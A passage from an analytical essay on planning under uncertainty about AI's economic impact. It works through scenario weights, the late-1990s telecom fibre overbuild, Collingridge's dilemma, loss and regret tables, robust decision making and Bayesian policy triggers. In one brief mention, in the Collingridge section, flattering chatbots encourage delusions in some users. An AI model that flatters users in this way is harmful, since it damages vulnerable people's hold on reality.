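The weighted average is 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.7%, which matches none of the framings. A finance ministry that planned for 3.7% would expect too much tax revenue if either of the first two framings was right, and would be unprepared for the upheaval if the third was. The analyst should therefore report the whole distribution.

To do so, the analyst also has to say how uncertain growth would be under each framing. Suppose growth follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 points for the platform, 1 point for the slow technology and 2 points for the transformative change. The probabilities are then as follows.

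| Annual growth | Platform | Slow technology | Transformative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | 29% | 25% | 0% | 54% |
| 3–5% | 1% | 24% | 1% | 26% |
| Above 5% | 0% | 1% | 19% | 20% |

Median growth is 2.8%, almost a full point below the 3.7% average, so growth is more likely than not to be below 3%. There is only about a 16% chance that it will fall within half a point of the average. Over longer periods, the average growth rate also understates average output. After twenty years at 3.7%, output would be 2.07 times its starting level. Compounding each framing's growth separately and then averaging the results gives 2.28 times, because the fastest-growing case pulls further ahead every year.

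Narayanan and Kapoor warn against seeking a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, because mixing the assumptions of two worldviews can produce an inconsistent one. Weighting the framings avoids this problem, since each keeps its own assumptions and the analyst averages only the probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong. If they are right about that, it is another reason to report separate outcomes instead of a compromise.

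The weights are judgements, so the analyst should show how changing them affects the results. Moving 0.1 of the weight from the slow-technology framing to the transformative-change framing raises the average from 3.7% to 4.2% and the chance of growth above 5% from 20% to 29%. The median rises only from 2.8% to 3.0%. Two analysts who report only medians could therefore seem to agree even if one considers extreme growth much more likely. Labels can also distort the weights. Splitting the slow-technology framing into an "electricity" version and a "steam" version should not increase its total weight.

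A crash could happen under any of the other three framings, so the investment boom doesn't get its own weight. The analyst can estimate the chance of a crash under each. If that chance is 50% for the platform, 40% for the slow technology and 30% for the transformative change, the overall chance is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 41%. If a crash happened, the probability of the transformative framing would fall only from 20% to about 15% (0.06/0.41).

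## Deciding before the answer is known, and revising the view

The weights an analyst gives to rival framings are worth arguing about only if they can change what somebody does. In the late 1990s, American telecoms companies had to decide how much long-distance cable to lay. The decision depended mostly on how fast they thought internet traffic was growing, and many believed a figure that was far too high.

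### How telecoms companies overbuilt

A US Department of Commerce paper in April 1998 included the popular claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, citing an estimate by UUNET, one of the largest carriers (Odlyzko, *historical query concerning the Internet bubble*, 2010). But Odlyzko found that UUNET's executives had mostly been describing the capacity of their own network, not traffic on the whole internet.

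Simple arithmetic was enough to show that internet traffic had not kept doubling every three months. At the end of 1994 the main American network carried about 15 terabytes a month. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko calculated that doubling at that rate would have multiplied this almost 17 million times by the end of 2000. Each of 500 million users would have averaged 1.5 million bits a second, day and night, but most had modems limited to 28,000. Traffic grew that fast only in 1995 and 1996, and doubled about once a year before and afterwards.

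Internet traffic was also a small part of the total. At the end of 1997 it took up 10% of long-distance capacity, while business data lines and voice calls took up 45% each. Odlyzko, in *What caused the telecom crash*, gives annual growth rates of 100% for the internet, 40% for the business lines and 10% for voice. Over four years, these rates multiply total demand by

*0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ = 4.0*

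and demand did grow about fourfold by the end of 2001. If internet traffic had doubled every 100 days, the first term alone would have been about 2,500. Capacity grew about 500 times, mainly because new equipment sent far more data down each fibre. That was a fifth of the growth that the popular claim required, and more than a hundred times the growth that customers needed. In 2000 the head of the carrier Level 3 told financial analysts that the supply of American fibre could not possibly meet demand within the next few years. His reasoning was sound, but his growth rate was wrong.

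Companies laid $90 billion worth of fibre between 1997 and 2001 (Dallas Fed, 2002, *Is Telecom Disconnected or Just on Hold?*). In April 2001 customers were using less than 3% of the long-distance network. Few companies had improved the local lines into homes and offices, so many people who wanted faster connections couldn't get them. Shares in makers of communications equipment fell by 86% in eighteen months, a loss of $793 billion. By October 2002 the industry had lost nearly 500,000 jobs and a reported $2 trillion of market value, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission told investors (Powell, 2002, *Remarks of Michael K. Powell*).

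A company could forecast growth correctly and still fail. Global Crossing, which laid cables under the Atlantic, planned for traffic to double every year, and traffic did double. But as Odlyzko (2023) explains in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, the company also assumed that rivals would struggle to get undersea fibre, ships and permits. Many rivals, inspired partly by the exaggerated growth figures, did get them, and Global Crossing went bankrupt. An investor therefore also has to forecast how other people will act on their beliefs, including false ones.

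Customers did much better than investors. High-speed connections in American homes rose from 2 million to 74 million between 2000 and 2010, while the country's telecoms networks lost nearly $200 billion of their investors' money, according to Fortune's *Telecom investors the 21st century's biggest chumps* (2011). The surplus cable's contribution is less clear. Network Computing's *VoIP Lights Up "Dark Fiber"* (2006) reported that companies were beginning to use it, but several years later Communications of the ACM's *Dark Fiber Is Lighting Up* found that much of it was still idle and that nobody knew how much. Odlyzko's impression is that much of the fibre from around 2000 never carried traffic, because better fibre came on the market.

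### Collingridge's dilemma

The telecoms investors would have done better to wait for reliable figures, but waiting can also do harm. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that society can easily change a technology while it is new, but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, companies, workers and customers depend on the technology, and "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

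*Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that history refutes the dilemma if it is taken literally to mean that nobody can ever control a technology well. Governments have often succeeded when the technology was new but the harm was familiar, as when a new engine emitted gases that chemists already understood. They usually acted late, after millions of dirty cars were on the road, but they caught up. Aviation and nuclear power have also been much safer than people feared in the 1970s, although Collingridge considered nuclear power the clearest case of his dilemma. A small number of trained operators ran those systems, with several layers of protection against any one failure.

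Technologies have been harder to control when their harms depend on how people respond to them, or when their capabilities are broad and loosely defined. AI fits both descriptions. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that most observers did not expect AI companions to become popular, or flattering chatbots to encourage delusions in some users.

Collingridge also proposed ways to reduce the problem. His best-known advice was to prefer decisions that let people discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Genus and Stirling think later writers have neglected his other suggestions, such as keeping several technical options open, which is easier with many small units than with a few large ones. A utility that orders too many solar farms can stop after a year, but if it orders too many reactors, it may still be paying for them ten years later.

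### Comparing the losses

A loss table lists the loss from each choice in each possible world. Suppose a government can prepare fully for a new technology now, prepare in stages, or wait. Under the staged plan, it pays for inspectors and testing laboratories immediately and adds the remaining preparations only if the technology proves transformative. The figures are illustrative and include the cost of the policy and any harm it fails to prevent.

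| Choice | Loss if effects are limited | Loss if effects are transformative |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 | 40 |
| Prepare in stages | 3 | 53 |
| Wait | 0 | 100 |

If *p* is the probability of transformative effects, the expected loss is 10 + 30*p* for acting now, 3 + 50*p* for staging and 100*p* for waiting. Waiting and staging have equal expected losses at *p* = 6% (100*p* = 3 + 50*p*), and staging and acting now have equal expected losses at *p* = 35% (3 + 50*p* = 10 + 30*p*). Waiting is best below 6%, staging between 6 and 35%, and acting now above 35%. At the earlier example's 20% weight on the transformative framing, the expected losses are 16 for acting now, 13 for staging and 20 for waiting. Two ministers who put the probability at 10% and 30% can agree on staging without agreeing on the probability.

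Another rule uses regret instead of probabilities. The regret of a choice is how much more it costs than the best choice for the world that occurs. Waiting is best in the limited world, at a cost of 0, and acting now is best in the transformative world, at a cost of 40.

| Choice | Regret if limited | Regret if transformative | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Prepare in stages | 3 | 13 | 13 |
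| Wait | 0 | 60 | 60 |

A government that wants to minimise its largest regret should act now, because acting now risks a regret of 10 in the limited world and staging risks 13 in the transformative one. This differs from the expected-loss answer at 20% because the regret rule leaves out how likely each world is. If the limited world is four times as likely as the transformative one, the regret of 10 should count for more than it does under this rule.

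Adding an option that nobody wants can also change the result of the regret rule. Suppose the government could dismiss its existing inspectors, which would save 5 in the limited world and cost 300 in the transformative one. At a 20% chance of the transformative world, this is by far the worst option, with an expected loss of 56. But it reduces the smallest possible loss in the limited world from 0 to −5, so the largest regret from acting now rises from 10 to 15. The largest regret from staging stays at 13, so the rule now favours staging.

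A compromise is to apply regret only to the range of probabilities that people can defend. If that range is 10 to 50%, the expected loss from acting now is at most 5 higher than from staging, at 10%, while the expected loss from staging is at most 3 higher than from acting now, at 50%. Staging therefore has the smaller maximum regret, and the government has used what it knows about the odds.

### Finding the conditions in which a plan fails

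So far we have assumed that a government following the staged plan always detects a transformative technology in time. If the warning doesn't arrive in time, the government loses the 3 it spent on staging as well as the 100 it would have lost by waiting. The table shows how the case for staging depends on the chance of a timely warning.

| Chance of a timely warning | Staging is best when the probability of transformative effects is |
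|---|---|
| 100% | 6–35% |
| 70% | 9–20% |
| 50% | 12–16% |
| Below 42% | Never |

This is a small version of robust decision making, a method that RAND researchers developed for problems with no agreed probabilities. As *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) explains, analysts simulate a proposed plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions, rather than starting from a single best estimate. They then search the results for the conditions that best separate the futures where the plan fails from those where it works, change the plan to cope with those conditions, and test it again. For the staged plan, the obvious change is to spend more on getting the warning.

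The US Bureau of Reclamation and the seven states that share the Colorado River used the method in a study of the river's next fifty years, published in 2012. The study found that Lake Mead, the largest reservoir, was at risk if the river's flow averaged less than about 15 million acre-feet (18.5 cubic kilometres) a year and fell below about 13 million during an eight-year drought. The first figure is close to the twentieth-century average, so existing plans could fail without a dramatic change in the climate. *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (Groves, Fischbach and Bloom, 2012) reports that saving water in cities and on farms and removing salt from groundwater helped consistently. Other measures, such as desalinating seawater, could help in futures that needed more investment.

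### Paying to keep a choice open

A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. It is valuable when the investment is hard to reverse and better information is coming. Suppose a network costs 100 to build and will be worth either 150 or 70, with equal probability. Building now has an expected profit of 110 − 100 = 10. A company that can wait until it knows the value will build only if the network is worth 150, for an expected profit of 0.5 × 50 = 25. Waiting is better unless the delay costs more than 15, even though building now would be profitable on average.

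Some telecoms companies bought a physical version of such an option. Odlyzko writes that when they dug a trench, they commonly laid four conduits, which are empty pipes for cable, and put fibre in only one. The extra pipes were cheap compared with digging. When better fibre became available, at least some companies pulled it through the spare conduits without digging again. The designers of Lisbon's suspension bridge, which opened in 1966, similarly made it strong enough to carry a railway, and Portugal added the tracks in 1999.

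Adaptive pathways extend this idea to a sequence of decisions. Planners map out which measures could follow each other and choose which observations would prompt a switch. Britain's Environment Agency plans London's flood defences this way. Its Thames Estuary 2100 plan includes several possible sequences of measures to the end of the century, depending on how fast the sea rises, and the agency monitors ten indicators of change. In 2023 it brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050.

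The signal to switch has to come well before the danger. If sea defences will fail after a rise of 90 centimetres and new ones take thirty years to build, construction must start at 60 centimetres when the sea is rising by one centimetre a year. If the sea might rise twice as fast, construction must start at 30 centimetres.

### Does robustness hide the probabilities?

Critics say these methods only hide the probability judgements. Someone has to choose which futures to simulate, and leaving one out amounts to giving it a probability of zero. A team that recommends the plan that succeeds in the most futures is treating those futures as equally likely. For example, a telecoms company in 1998 could have tested its plans only against traffic growth of 700 to 1,500% a year and concluded that laying more cable was robust.

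Defenders reply that the method is meant to identify the conditions for failure, not count successes. Decision-makers can then ask how likely those conditions would have to be before they chose differently, as with the 35% threshold in the loss table. On this view, people consider the probabilities last, when they can argue about them openly. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) goes further and warns that seeking predictions can itself be counterproductive.

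The reply answers the complaint about counting but not the one about omitted futures, because no search can find a failure in a future that nobody simulated. The best protection is to have people who disagree with the plan choose some of the futures. In 1998, one sceptic who insisted on testing growth of 100% a year would have been enough.

### RAND's advice on artificial general intelligence

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts of artificial general intelligence the way defence planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a plausible and serious crisis without first agreeing on its probability.

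Many people argue for preparing early because preparing too late could do more harm than preparing too soon. If very capable AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, the damage could be severe. If it arrives in 2050, governments that prepared early will have spent money too soon, but on testing facilities and technical staff that are useful anyway. Sarma and colleagues also give the opposing case that badly designed rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors and discourage research, and that nobody can measure how many inventions were lost. They add that the argument for preparing early could justify almost any amount of precaution.

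If hidden costs made the loss from acting now 20 higher in both worlds of the loss table than its supporters thought, its expected loss would be 30 + 30*p*. That is higher than the expected loss from staging at every probability, even 100%. An argument from uneven costs therefore needs an estimate of the costs of early action as well as the disaster it might prevent.

Sarma et al. look for measures that would be worthwhile no matter when such AI arrived, like technical expertise in government. They then sort other policies by what should prompt them.

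| Policy area | When to act | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When a dangerous capability exists, before release | Harm does not require wide use |
| Research and competitiveness | Continuously | Skills and infrastructure take years to build |
| Jobs and education | When economic effects appear | Governments can observe displacement and wages |

Governments can wait for evidence before paying for large retraining programmes, but they need to pass the laws and set aside the money before that evidence arrives. Sarma and colleagues warn that if AI automates office work suddenly, ordinary retraining may not be enough, because comparable new jobs may not appear in time.

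Their advice on research and competitiveness is too broad. Stopping and restarting research programmes is wasteful, as they argue, but their category also includes computing infrastructure. How much of that to build depends heavily on the growth rate, as the telecoms companies discovered.

They also suggest triggers, observations chosen in advance that will prompt a change of view or policy. Besides the multiweek software projects mentioned earlier, one trigger is the automation of more than half of AI research, which would undermine plans that assume slow progress. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026. That is about half the threshold, although the estimate covers only one company and "led" is not the same as "automated".

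Fast growth makes the timing of triggers as important for AI as it is for flood defences. Time horizons that double every 3.6 months grow about a hundredfold in two years. If a government wants a law in force by the time public models can do a working year of software tasks, about 2,000 hours, and the law takes two years to pass, it must start when the time horizon is about 20 hours, and METR's figure for November was already 27 hours.

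Sarma and colleagues nevertheless advise against "trip wires" that set off a policy automatically. AI systems have passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks without any one of these events changing policy dramatically, partly because people dispute what crossing each threshold means. A reasonable compromise is for a crossed threshold to trigger an automatic review, with the response left open. The government would commit to reconsidering the policy within, say, sixty days, and to publishing its reasons if it did nothing.

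### Writing down what would change the view

A trigger is informative only if it is more likely under one framing than another. The analyst should therefore write down its probability under each framing before anyone knows the result. The table gives illustrative probabilities for three possible triggers, starting from the earlier weights of 30% for the computing platform, 50% for the slow general-purpose technology and 20% for transformative change.

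| Trigger | Platform | Slow technology | Transformative | Transformative weight if yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A public model reaches a 160-hour time horizon by the end of 2027 | 55% | 65% | 85% | 26% | 9% |
| An outside audit finds by the end of 2028 that AI does over half the research at a leading AI company | 15% | 25% | 75% | 47% | 7% |
| US output per hour grows by at least 3% a year on average from 2027 to 2031 | 10% | 20% | 60% | 48% | 11% |

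If the audit finds that AI does at least half the research, we multiply the starting odds of 30 to 50 to 20 by the likelihoods of 15, 25 and 75. This gives 450 to 1,250 to 1,500. Dividing each by the total of 3,200 gives new weights of 14% for the platform, 39% for the slow technology and 47% for transformative change. If the audit finds that AI does less than half the research, the likelihoods are 85, 75 and 25, and the weight on transformative change falls from 20% to 7%.

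An increase from 20 to 47% crosses the loss table's 35% threshold, so the government should stop staging and act now. The time-horizon trigger would attract far more news coverage but wouldn't change the decision, because staging is best whether the weight moves to 26% or 9%. The productivity trigger is about as informative as the audit, but its answer will arrive more than three years later.

An analyst can check such a table by averaging the possible revised weights according to how likely each result is. The average should equal the weight before the audit. Given the starting weights, the audit has a 32% chance of a yes, and 0.32 × 47% + 0.68 × 7% is about 20%, which matches. An analyst therefore can't expect, on average, to become more convinced, and someone who is sure that the next piece of evidence will raise the probability should raise it now.

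Forecasts of advanced AI have mostly moved earlier over the past five years, which suggests that forecasters reacted too slowly to the evidence. But Sarma and colleagues report that in late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030. They consider this a healthy sign and think the difference hardly matters for planning.

The rows are not independent. A model that can do a month of software work makes it more likely that AI will do most of a company's research, whichever framing is right. So after one trigger occurs, the analyst has to reconsider the likelihoods for the others and record the new likelihoods before knowing whether those triggers will occur.

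### One disappointing release

Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. They denied that the release supported their thesis and asked how reliable people's evidence could have been if one product update was enough to change their minds. They also thought people had misjudged the product, since OpenAI's chief executive had said in some statements that its aim was usability, not a leap in ability.

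A disappointing flagship AI model should usually change the odds of transformative change only slightly. Suppose such a release had a 30% chance of happening if AI was heading for transformative change and a 40% chance if it wasn't. Someone who had put the probability of transformative change at 20% should lower it to 16%. Lowering it to 5% would require the disappointment to be almost five times as likely without transformative change as with it. That is hard to believe, because companies choose when to release products, what to call them and how much to promise.

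A trend across many models is better evidence than the reaction to any one of them. METR put GPT-5's time horizon at a little over two hours, up from about one hour for the best public model in March 2025. Progress on that measure had not slowed, and anyone who concluded that it had was reacting mainly to the marketing. The same caution applies to impressive releases, because unusual ones are more likely to make the news.

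### When every result has an excuse

An analyst can also revise a view too little, since supporters of both slow diffusion and transformative change can explain away almost any result. Their explanations may be true, but a result isn't evidence for a view if the analyst would have accepted the opposite result as consistent with it too.

Writing down likelihoods in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result, because the analyst has already stated how probable that result would be under each view. Suppose an audit finds that AI does most of a company's research, and a supporter of slow diffusion objects that the work was routine. If the trigger for revising the view did not exclude routine work, the supporter should still accept the update and write a stricter trigger for next time. Analysts who find a fault in the measurement should ask whether they would have objected to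 it if they had liked the result.

People may also have reasons to leave a false belief uncorrected. By the late 1990s, engineers at the large internet carriers could see that traffic wasn't doubling every 100 days, but they didn't say so in public. Andrew Odlyzko, in *summary on Internet traffic growth myths*, reports that some kept quiet out of loyalty to their colleagues, and that the claim was useful in arguments over budgets. At the end of 2000, he persuaded managers at AT&T that internet traffic was only doubling each year. AT&T's own traffic was growing about fourfold, so its market share was rising, yet many of the managers seemed disappointed. They had believed that internet traffic was growing tenfold and that AT&T was losing market share, which was a good argument for more money.

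Funding for the people who judge whether a trigger has occurred should therefore not depend on the answer. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting bodies to be independent of the organisations whose future they predict. It also helps if opponents choose the triggers together. Narayanan and Kapoor have joined several attempts to agree on indicators with people who expect superintelligence soon. They also plan to turn their tests of AI agents into an early-warning system for capabilities that could have large effects. They regard such capabilities as necessary for those effects but not always sufficient, so both sides would need to agree on separate triggers for AI's use and its economic effects.
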